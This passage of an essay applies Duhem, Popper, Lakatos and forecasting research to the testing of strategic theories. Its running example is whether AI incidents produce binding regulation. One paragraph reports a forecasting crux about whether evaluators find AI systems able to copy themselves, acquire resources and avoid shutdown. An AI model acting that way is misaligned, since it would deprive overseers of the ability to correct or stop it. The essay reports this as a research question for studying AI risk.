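# Why strategic theories resist falsification: auxiliary assumptions and the reinterpretation of failed predictions

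## What a failed prediction shows about a strategy

A strategic theory is a claim that certain actions, in certain conditions, will cause a political or military result. Generals, diplomats and campaigners all work from such theories. A general might believe that bombing a country's cities will make its government sue for peace, and a campaigner might believe that a frightening accident will push parliaments to regulate an industry. Strategic theories are hard to falsify, which means to show by observation that they are false. When the predicted result doesn't occur, people who hold the theory can usually blame some circumstance, such as too few bombers or too small an accident, and they are sometimes right.

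Philosophers of science have studied the same difficulty in physics for more than a century, and probability theorists and psychologists of expert judgement have since taken it up. They all want to know when it is reasonable to blame a failed prediction on something other than the theory. A failed prediction establishes rather little by logic alone.

### Strategies as causal claims

American officers usually learn strategy as a matching of ends (goals), ways (courses of action) and means (resources). Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, recalls arguing almost ten years earlier that this formula turns strategy into an exercise in allocating resources. He proposed defining strategy as a "theory of success" so that strategists would focus on causing the result they want. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, makes a similar argument.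 He describes a strategist's concept as an "untested hypothesis" that promises to attain the ends of policy within the means available, and he quotes the strategic theorist Colin Gray, who wrote that "strategies are theories". Jakobsen (2022) adds that strategists can use a theory of success to judge, before anyone has acted, how likely the chosen ways and means are to bring about the ends, but that it does not explain where the strategy came from.

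If a strategy is a causal hypothesis, some parts of it matter more than others. Hoffman's example of a strategy with a clear causal logic is containment, the American policy towards the Soviet Union in the Cold War, which rested on the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that the Soviet system would decay from within. Somebody who gave up the idea of internal decay would have needed a different strategy, but one who only changed his mind about how long the decay would take, or which allies would hold firm in the meantime, could have gone on practising containment.

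A strategy's core claim is the causal idea it cannot give up without becoming a different strategy. An auxiliary assumption is any further assumption people need to get a definite prediction from the core claim. Scientific theories divide in the same way. Gershman (2018) points out in *How to never be wrong* that an astronomer reading a telescope relies on assumptions about optics. Those assumptions are not part of the astronomical theory, and a different instrument would require different ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called the auxiliary assumptions a "protective belt" around the core.

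One claim about artificial intelligence, H, is that visible harm from AI creates the political will to restrain it. Suppose an AI system causes serious harm, well short of catastrophe. People in the field call such an incident a warning shot if they take it to show a larger danger to come. Someone who holds H will want to predict something observable. The natural prediction, O, is that a government will adopt a binding measure, meaning one that AI developers must obey, as opposed to a pledge, a summit declaration or a hearing.

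H does not yield O by itself. The forecaster needs at least five auxiliary assumptions:

- A1: people attribute the harm to AI, and not to a careless operator or an ordinary software fault.
- A2: officials read the harm as a sign of worse to come.
- A3: a workable measure is ready for them to adopt.
- A4: no stronger pressure opposes it.
- A5: enough time has passed for a government to act.

The forecast that harm will lead to a law depends on several assumptions. Harm creates political will only if people identify its cause and are alarmed by it. Political will produces a law only if a measure is ready, opposition is weak and enough time has passed. There are other assumptions too, such as that the government has jurisdiction over the developer.

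### Duhem's argument

In the usual picture of refutation, a hypothesis H implies an observation O, O turns out to be false, and so H is false. The inference is valid, and some scientific claims can be tested this simply. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) gives the example of Kepler's first law, which states that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If astronomers record many positions of a planet and no such ellipse fits them, the law is false.

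The claim about AI and political will does not face the evidence like that. Its argument runs:

Suppose a strategic theory (H) and five auxiliary assumptions (A1 to A5) together imply an outcome (O). If O does not occur, at least one of these six claims is false.

This form of the argument comes from Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who wrote in the early twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem observes that a physicist who sets out to refute a proposition never derives the prediction from that proposition alone. The physicist also uses a group of theories that he accepts without dispute. If the predicted effect does not appear, he learns that the proposition or at least one of these theories is wrong, but he cannot tell from the experiment which.

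Six claims, each either true or false, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. H is true in 32 of them and false in the other 32. The failed prediction rules out only the combination in which all six claims are true, which leaves 31 with H true and 32 with H false. Little can therefore be deduced from one failed prediction. These counts are not probabilities, since nobody thinks the combinations are equally likely, and deciding how much to blame each claim requires an estimate of how likely each was before the failure.

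By the same arithmetic, the failed prediction refutes the core claim, H, only if all five assumptions are independently confirmed. If investigators establish that people did attribute the harm to AI, the number of surviving combinations drops from 63 to 31. If they also establish that officials read the incident as a sign of worse to come, it drops to 15. Confirming the other three assumptions reduces it to 7, then 3, and finally 1, the combination in which all five assumptions are true and H is false. Duhem makes the equivalent point that a physicist's conclusion is exactly as secure as his confidence in everything else he assumed.

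Suppose instead that investigators find one of the assumptions false, such as the assumption that a workable measure existed. Then the absence of a law is no evidence against H, because the forecaster had no grounds for predicting one. Excuses for failed strategies therefore deserve consideration. A true excuse shows that the failed prediction never tested the strategy, but people who hold the strategy are apt to forget that this does not count as a success.

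Duhem drew his examples from optics. The physicist Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and bright bands, but when he set it up, no bands appeared. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could still keep Neumann's assumption by giving up a different one, that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. If brightness measures potential energy instead, Wiener's result no longer contradicts Neumann's assumption.

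Duhem compares a physicist whose prediction has failed to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and so has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one.

### How far the argument reaches

Duhem limited his argument to physics. He thought a physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerves control movement can test this directly, by cutting one and seeing whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling, though he conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer relies on physics. Gillies agrees that the argument has a limit but thinks Duhem drew it in the wrong place, because physics contains some laws that observation can refute directly, and other sciences contain high-level hypotheses that it cannot. In his view, whether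 the argument applies depends on how far a hypothesis is from anything one can observe. By that standard it clearly applies to the claim about AI, since nobody observes "political will" except through its supposed effects.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine removed the limit. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) held that our statements about the world can be tested against experience "only as a corporate body", which for him meant the whole of science, including mathematics and logic. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. A man who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when he walks down it, can keep his belief by deciding that he hallucinated, or even by amending the laws of logic. Quine did not recommend such revisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of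 Scientific Theory* explains, he thought that people naturally prefer the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least.

People often combine the two views as the "Duhem–Quine thesis", but the difference between them matters for strategy. If a failed prediction called all of human belief into question, nobody could list the assumptions that might be wrong. Gillies rightly points out that the astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus used many assumptions, but not the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. They were testing a large group of assumptions that was still far smaller than the whole of science. A forecast about AI legislation likewise depends on a list of assumptions that somebody could write down. Duhem also did not claim that a theory can always be rescued from a failed prediction, and Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that critics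 who read him that way have misread him.

The best-known attack on Quine's version is Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), which distinguishes two readings of the claim that one "can" cling to any theory. If Quine means that people are psychologically capable of it, he is right, but the point is uninteresting. If he means that it is always *rational*, he needs an argument, and Laudan finds none. Logic guarantees only that one can always restore consistency by dropping, without replacement, whichever auxiliary assumption produced the bad prediction. Nobody has shown that there is always a suitable substitute from which the observed result would follow. Even if there were, the patched theory would not necessarily deserve belief over a rival that did without the patch.

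Dropping an assumption also weakens the theory. Suppose that no law follows an AI incident, and that a defender of H responds by dropping the assumption that officials read such harm as a sign of worse to come. H is now consistent with the facts, but it no longer gives any reason to expect a law after the *next* incident. H also no longer explains any earlier episode that it explained with the help of that assumption, so it loses whatever support it drew from that episode. Laudan holds that one can rationally retain a theory only if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for its known rivals. One obvious rival to H is the view that organised interests decide what AI law a country gets, and that incidents hardly matter.

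In Quine's defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rules of good reasoning on which Laudan relies are themselves beliefs. On Quine's view they are as open to revision as any others, so Laudan cannot simply take them for granted. This seems fair, but it matters less in arguments about strategy, where the two sides nearly always share their rules of inference and disagree about what the officials were thinking.

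Duhem wrote that physicists must fall back on "good sense" where logic alone cannot guide them, and he gave the dispute over the nature of light as an example. Jean-Baptiste Biot held that light consists of particles, and for years he answered each of Augustin Fresnel's experiments in favour of waves with another correction to the particle theory. He gave up after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the opposite of what the particle theory implied. Duhem insists that Biot could have held out without contradicting himself, though doing so would have shown a lack of good sense.

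Duhem's appeal to good sense plausibly describes how such disputes end, but it is not much use as a rule for ending one. He admits that good sense is vague, that each side claims to have it, and that vanity clouds it. His own career is awkward for his view, since Gillies records that he rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Here, a repair means a change to an auxiliary assumption, made after a failed prediction, that keeps the core claim. Two episodes in astronomy show how hard it is to tell a good repair from a bad one when it is made.

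By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's theory and changed the assumption that the solar system had seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune 52 arcminutes (a little less than one degree) from the predicted place.

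Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun drifts slowly round, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 he calculated that their pull accounted for 527 arcseconds of drift per century, but the true figure was 38 arcseconds higher, a difference of about a hundredth of a degree. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) recounts how he again proposed an unseen mass, this time between Mercury and the Sun. At first he doubted that it could be a single planet, because a planet big enough would outshine Mercury and somebody should have noticed it during an eclipse. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a small dark spot cross the face of the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, came away convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet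 Vulcan.

Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again. Observers looked for it at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 and found nothing. At the eclipse of 1878 the American astronomer James Craig Watson reported a strange reddish star near the Sun, but Vulcan remained unconfirmed. Le Verrier had died the year before, still believing that Vulcan existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the drift by replacing Newton's theory of gravity with his own. By then Simon Newcomb had refined the estimate of the unexplained drift to 41.24 arcseconds per century, give or take 2.09. In *Foundation of General Relativity* (1916), Einstein reports that his theory gives 43, with no extra planet.

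The same astronomer made the same kind of repair to the same theory, and was right once and wrong once. He could not have known from logic alone which repair would fail. Good sense would not have helped either. If anything, it favoured Vulcan, because the discrepancy was tiny, the theory was the most successful in science, and the same kind of repair had just worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes these cases as a reason to expect little help from Duhem's appeal to good sense, which seems right.

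Astronomers could tell the successful repair from the failed one because they could check each independently of the theory it protected. An unseen planet has a position, and people can point telescopes at it. But the failed searches alone did not make astronomers abandon Newton's theory. Mercury's excess drift remained unexplained for more than half a century, until a better theory was available. Finding Neptune did not prove Newton right either, because the repair was correct but the core claim it rescued turned out to be false.

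### Why strategies are harder to test than orbits

Strategists have far fewer observations to test their theories against than Le Verrier did. Mercury orbits the Sun about four times a year, and astronomers had generations of observations, but there was only one Cold War. Hoffman traces containment to Kennan's expectation of internal decay, and also notes that many people credit the end of the Cold War to Ronald Reagan's strategy, which set out to defeat communism rather than contain it. Supporters of either strategy can cite the Soviet collapse as evidence, and no one can rerun the 1980s without the arms build-up. Serious AI incidents are also few, and any two will differ in several of the five assumptions at once, so if a law followed one but not the other, people could still disagree about why.

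Unlike planets, opponents also respond to forecasts about them. Hoffman criticizes President Eisenhower's "New Look", which relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, partly because it left the adversary no say in what happened next. In the AI case, developers who expect an incident to bring on binding rules have good reason to prepare for one, perhaps by drafting voluntary pledges to offer in place of a law. If they prepare well, opposition to a binding measure will be strong because they believed H, and the prediction could fail even though H was true.

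It can also be unclear what counts as the result. Newcomb gave his figure for Mercury with a margin of error, and Einstein's number either fell inside it or did not. By contrast, the 1991 war against Iraq achieved its stated aim of freeing Kuwait, yet Hoffman judges that in the long run it was a triumph without success. Whether the war supports the strategy behind it depends on which result one had in mind. "Political will" is at least as open to interpretation. After an incident that produced no law, a defender of H might point to a parliamentary hearing and say that this was the sort of thing H predicted all along. That would be a protective reinterpretation, which redescribes the event, the prediction or the result so that it no longer counts against the core claim. Laudan remarks that a believer who saves his sentence about brick houses by letting "Elm Street" refer to Oak Street has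 kept the words but given up what they asserted.

The main problem is that strategists can seldom examine the assumptions one at a time. Often nobody has written them down. Hoffman complains that policymakers and military leaders too often leave their assumptions about cause and effect implicit and untested. Even with a list, the five assumptions in the AI example vary widely in how well anyone could check them. Surveys and press coverage would show whether people blamed AI for the harm, and a search of draft bills would show whether a workable measure was ready. It is much harder to establish how officials privately interpreted the incident, because their public statements also serve other purposes.

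The assumption about opposing pressure is even harder to test. Lobbying budgets roughly indicate how strong the opposition was, but people usually infer that it was stronger from the measure's failure, which is what they are trying to explain. A forecaster who never named a date can also deny that enough time has passed, however many years go by.

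## The view that a strategy must state in advance what would refute it

An obvious remedy for unwritten assumptions is to record them in advance, along with the result that would count against the strategy. The best-known defender of this remedy is Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. He thought that people who wait until a prediction fails to decide what the failure means can always dismiss it.

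### Popper's case against rescue moves

Popper held that a statement tells us about the world only to the extent that it rules something out. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so nobody can refute it or use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Planners face the same problem. Suppose a legislator's aide is deciding whether to draft an emergency AI bill now, so that it is ready when an incident occurs. The aide consults someone who believes that visible harm from AI creates the political will to restrain it. If that person would regard a law, a hearing, a voluntary pledge and inaction as equally compatible with this belief, the aide has learned nothing about whether to draft the bill, even if the belief is true.

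In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper traces this view to his youth in Vienna. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. A follower of Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove that they dared, one to commit a crime and the other to attempt a rescue. Admirers were impressed that these theories fitted every case, but Popper came to see this as a weakness. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted how far starlight would bend near the Sun, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have found him wrong.

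Popper's complaint about Marxism is closer to what happens with a strategy. He thought that Marx had made testable predictions about the coming social revolution, and that events had refuted them. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. In Popper's view, this rescued the theory but made it untestable.

Popper called such moves "conventionalist stratagems", after the view that the basic laws of physics are conventions, which no experiment can overturn. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) describes several. A theory's defenders can add an ad hoc hypothesis, change a definition, question the observer's reliability, or question the competence of whoever derived the prediction. If an AI incident leads to no law, a defender of H could say that the incident was too small, that a hearing counts as restraint, that reporters overlooked some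 quiet regulation, or that whoever forecast a law had misunderstood H.

Popper conceded that scientists can rescue a theory from a failed prediction, by adding assumptions or reinterpreting the result, without breaking a rule of logic. He proposed that they decide not to do so, except when a new assumption makes the theory easier to test, such as one that places an unseen planet at a stated position.

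He also wanted investigators to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. He asked whether psychoanalysts had ever discussed what clinical response would refute psychoanalysis itself, as opposed to one diagnosis. The timing matters because a supporter and a critic both have some reason to accept a fair threshold before they see the result and know which side each threshold favours.

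### Severe tests

A prediction stated in advance can still be too easy to fulfill. The American philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this problem, chiefly in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Her severity requirement is that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if false.

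A campaigner might predict that at least one of twenty governments will adopt a binding measure within three years of the next serious AI incident. If each government independently has a 10% chance of doing so anyway, for unrelated reasons, the chance that none of them acts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The prediction would come true about 88% of the time even if H were false, so its success would give H very little support. If the campaigner named a single government instead, the prediction would come true by luck only 10% of the time, and a success would give H meaningful support.

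The severity requirement also applies to critics. Suppose H is true, the named government will act only if all five auxiliary assumptions hold, and each has an independent 80% chance of holding. All five then hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the prediction would fail about two times in three even though H is true. A critic who concluded from such a failure that H was false would be relying on a weak test, because the failure was likely even if H were true.

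Popper wanted severe tests too, but he denied that passing them gives a theory any positive support. Mayo thinks it does, which makes her version more useful to a planner, who has to rely on some theory. She also rejects dividing blame for a failed prediction by assigning probabilities to hypotheses, and recommends checking for each possible error separately.

### Agreeing to treat some assumptions as settled

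Duhem's argument is an obvious objection to all this, because it applies however early the strategist announces the prediction.

Popper replied that every test relies on background knowledge that investigators accept for the time being. Rubin (2025), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a "Crisis" in Lakatos' Philosophy*, explains the reply with Popper's example of a thread. The hypothesis is that a thread breaks whenever its load exceeds its tensile strength, so a thread with a strength of one pound should break under a two-pound load. If the thread holds and everyone has accepted both measurements, the hypothesis is false. Popper distinguished refuting a theory in this sense from giving it up, which he thought involved other considerations. He required a reproducible effect before he would call a theory falsified, but on how often someone must actually reproduce it, he answered "in some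 cases not even once".

People arguing about AI law could settle some of their assumptions in the same way. Before any incident, a believer in H and a critic could agree that a particular draft bill is workable, allow governments two years to act, and commit to accepting a particular safety board's finding on whether AI caused the harm. The assumptions about officials' private views and about opposing pressure would be harder to settle.

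Such agreements have a drawback, which Rubin describes in discussing what Lakatos called "naïve methodological falsificationism". People who take this position want to refute causal theories, so during the test they accept that no other relevant factor is at work. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. For example, a black swan refutes the generalisation that all swans are white, but not the theory that being a swan causes a bird to be white, since some other gene might have overridden the usual cause. The black swan refutes the causal theory only for someone who has already accepted that nothing else interfered.

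Rubin thinks that accepting the clause, even temporarily, is a mistake. He considers it unrealistic, because nobody can account for every other cause, and inconsistent, because the same researchers or their colleagues will go on to study the factors they agreed to ignore. He also thinks it achieves nothing if researchers are going to reconsider those factors when they decide whether to drop the theory.

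Popper rejected the position as well. He said other things are never equal, and advised people to make specific, testable conjectures about which circumstances matter. But Rubin argues that Popper could do without the clause only because his theories were universal statements with no causal claims. This is a problem for applying Popper to strategy, because strategies are causal claims. A campaigner could replace H with a bare regularity, such as "whenever an AI incident kills more than a hundred people in a country, its government adopts a binding measure within two years". One counterexample would refute that, but the regularity doesn't explain why governments act, so it gives no guidance about incidents of a different kind.

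Psychologists have had this argument about failed replications. When researchers repeated 100 published psychology studies, they rated only 39% of the effects as replicated. Some psychologists concluded that many of the original findings were false. Others suggested that unrecognised differences between the original studies and the repeats had changed the results, an explanation one critic called a "cop-out". As Rubin points out, a failed repeat refutes the original theory only for people who accept that the two studies were alike in every relevant way. People comparing two AI incidents face the same difficulty.

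Rubin's objections seem right about what to believe but less damaging when it comes to deciding what to do. A scientist can leave open indefinitely whether other causes interfered, but a ministry has to decide by some date whether to keep paying for a strategy. It can agree in advance to stop if a stated result has not appeared, without claiming that the missing result would prove the strategy false. Such a rule settles what the ministry will do while the argument about causes continues, so it isn't redundant in the way Rubin describes. It will sometimes make the ministry abandon a sound strategy that had bad luck.

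### Theory failure and implementation failure

Evaluators of social programmes can reduce that risk by writing down every step between the activity and the result, then measuring each one. This helps them distinguish two kinds of failure, which the American sociologist Edward Suchman described in the 1960s. A programme may never start the intended causal process, or it may start the process without getting the desired effect. Carol Weiss and later evaluators call the first implementation failure and the second theory failure.

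In this invented example, a campaign group plans a capability demonstration, a display of what an AI system can do that is expected to change minds. The group will show legislators an AI system breaking into a replica of a power company's network. It invites 100 legislators chosen at random from a parliament of 200 and leaves the other 100 uninvited for comparison. Before sending the invitations, it publishes the lowest number it would accept at each step. The last two columns show two possible outcomes.

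| Step | Minimum stated in advance | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited legislators who attend | 60 | 14 | 71 |
| Attenders who rate the danger higher a month later | 30 | 9 | 44 |
| Invited legislators who sponsor a binding bill within a year | 15 | 2 | 3 |

In both outcomes hardly anyone sponsored a bill, and a group that had counted only sponsors could have explained the two results however it liked. In outcome A, most of the people who came were more worried afterwards, but very few came. That is an implementation failure, and it gives little evidence about whether worried legislators act. In outcome B, the legislators came and grew worried, but hardly any sponsored a bill. If three of the 100 uninvited legislators also sponsored one, the group has no sign that the extra worry produced any extra support. That is a theory failure, and the group can no longer blame poor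 attendance or an unconvincing display.

The distinction is not always so clear. Suppose that 71 legislators attend and only five leave more worried. The group could blame a badly made demonstration, which is a problem of implementation, or a critic could say that demonstrations do not worry legislators, which is a problem of theory. Neither explanation would count against H, which concerns what happens after people have seen harm. "It was never properly tried" is also among the most common excuses for a failed strategy. The published minimums make this excuse harder to use because the group has already said what a proper attempt would involve.

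Measuring the steps also partly answers Rubin. He quotes Lakatos's suggestion that researchers can test a *ceteris paribus* clause by naming possible interfering factors and checking whether each was present. If they look for many and find none, they can be somewhat confident that nothing else interfered. Although this is not a logical refutation, planners seldom need that level of certainty.

### Whether advance commitment changes what people do

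The best experimental evidence comes from business. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups, collecting data at sixteen points over about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on how to get market feedback and judge whether their idea was feasible. The researchers also taught the treated founders to set out a theory of why the idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. Founders in the control group followed their own intuitions about how to use the feedback.

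The treated firms performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were not more likely to drop out in the early stages. In 2024 Camuffo and a partly different team published a larger study of 759 firms, which pooled the original trial with three more. There, treated founders were more likely to abandon their idea altogether. Treated firms also tended to make a few radical changes of direction, while untreated firms more often made none or kept making them.

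These results suggest that people who spell out and test a theory become more willing to give it up, as Popper would have hoped. But the training taught several habits at once, so the trials cannot show how much of the effect came from stating tests in advance. A founder can also test a theory by interviewing thirty customers in a fortnight, an opportunity the architects of containment did not have.

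Governments could make more use of the many smaller judgements their officials make. Friedman (2025) observes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it may have judged badly or been unlucky. One battle is not enough to tell which, but an evaluator who collects every battle that generals gave themselves a 70% chance of winning can check whether they won about 70% of them.

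Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials attending four military colleges to give the probability that each of thirty to forty statements was true. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts. Statements that officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

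Friedman summarised each person's accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. An official who gives 75% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, and anyone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% did worse than 0.25. On the whole, they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

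The officials were also too ready to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but over 280 such questions they added up to 110%. This matters for strategy because a planning staff usually asks whether its plan will work, and much less often asks how likely it is to fail.

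Friedman then showed a random group of officials a short account of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which they spent an average of two minutes on. They scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who had not seen it, and 91% of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. This is encouraging, though a survey measures quick intuitions rather than the work of a planning staff. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. His experiment tested feedback, and he did not ask anyone to commit to a test of a strategy.

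Scoring forecasts in bulk can show how far to trust a forecaster, but not whether a particular strategy is sound. It also requires officials to state probabilities and someone to keep the records. Friedman reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

### An attempt to agree on tests of AI risk

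In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about the danger of AI to do roughly what Popper recommended. In this method, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics. Nine were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists in relevant fields. The other eleven were worried about AI and were mostly safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The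 median initial estimate was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%. Outside events contributed to even that small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 at the time. The two sides could describe each other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

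The groups and the researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers should change somebody's estimate. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

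Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with a typical pair, called Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If testers find the abilities, Blake would rise to only 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If testers do not find them, Yael would drop to 19.4%, while Blake would hardly move. The pair's combined judgement is that the second outcome is more likely, so on average they expect to end up about one percentage point closer.

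Arithmetic, rather than stubbornness, explains some of this. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently believe she has more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because her estimate today would then have to be higher than 0.1%. The period to 2030 is also a small part of the period to 2100. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

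But the participants also disagreed about what the results of the agreed tests would mean. If METR found the dangerous abilities, some of the concerned participants would worry more, because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Others would worry less, because the finding would show that testers were catching the problem in time. One sceptic said that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. These points are reasonable, but they are also the start of a protective reinterpretation, made several years before any results.

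The questions about warning shots had the same difficulty. One concerned two separate events in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. The median sceptic gave this about a 0.2% chance, but would have raised the estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised the estimate to 37%. On a version of the question that participants spent about an hour on, the median concerned participant would have lowered it to 17%. The wording and the forecasts behind each median may account for part of the difference. Still, people who cannot say in advance whether a disaster would make them more or less worried can justify either reaction afterwards.

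Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, each group would have found it most informative to learn whether its own peers had changed their minds. Those peers were superforecasters for the sceptics and, for the concerned participants, five named researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics gave those researchers so little weight that if the researchers changed their minds, the typical gap would widen by about 10% on average.

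Scholars who have tried the method in other fields report somewhat more changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% of respondents reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. A collaboration on theories of consciousness ran into the problem of auxiliary assumptions. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, some theories yielded a prediction about a given experiment only with the help of extra hypotheses, so their supporters had little confidence in the prediction and little to lose if it failed. Looking for experiments about which every theory made a prediction could also lead to tests of peripheral matters.

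Most of the questions in the AI project will not have answers until 2030, but the institute has scored part of an earlier tournament, which it ran with 169 people in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated how soon an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected it in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. So far, neither group's record gives an outsider much reason to prefer its view of the long-term danger. Once the 2030 questions have answers, the institute plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically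 different views about existential risk.

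## The view that a strategy may protect its core claim if each repair predicts something new

Popper wanted people to decide in advance what would make them give up a theory. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this rule would have condemned some of the best work in science. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory, despite the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, until Einstein offered a better one. "Why aim at falsification at any price?" he asked in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Alan Musgrave. Since people can save any theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, he proposed setting standards for the changes.

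Lakatos had politics in mind as well as physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he wanted a standard that Soviet Marxism would fail. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before the regime imprisoned him, and he fled the country in 1956.

### The core, the belt and the plan

Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a succession of theories that share the same core claims, which he called the hard core. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The other assumptions astronomers needed for a prediction, such as the number of planets or how air bends light, belonged to what he called the protective belt.

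People working on a programme follow a rule called the "negative heuristic". When a prediction fails, they decide to change something in the belt rather than blame the hard core. Lakatos thought they might still have to abandon the core once the programme stopped predicting new facts.

The "positive heuristic" is a rough plan, made early on, for improving the protective belt. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed Sun. His third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave them and the Sun a size, set them spinning, and let the planets pull on one another. Lakatos points out that theoretical difficulties prompted the early changes, not failed observations. Newton must have known that his first versions were false, and he knew roughly what to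 do next.

Someone who believes H, that visible harm from AI creates the political will to restrain it, could plan in the same way. They might start with one government that faces no opposition, then add an industry lobby, then a coalition partner with other priorities, and say at each stage how the forecast should change. Without such a plan, they have to invent a new explanation after each failed forecast.

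### Why Lakatos judged a series of theories

A repaired theory fits the known facts because someone altered it to fit them, so the fit is little evidence that the repair was a good one. To judge the repair, one has to compare the new version with the previous one. For this reason Lakatos judged only series of theories, and he considered it a category mistake to call a single theory scientific.

He imagined a series in which people produce each theory by adding to the last one, or reinterpreting it, to deal with a failed prediction. Each new theory must keep at least as much content as the evidence had left standing in its predecessor. He then defined his terms:

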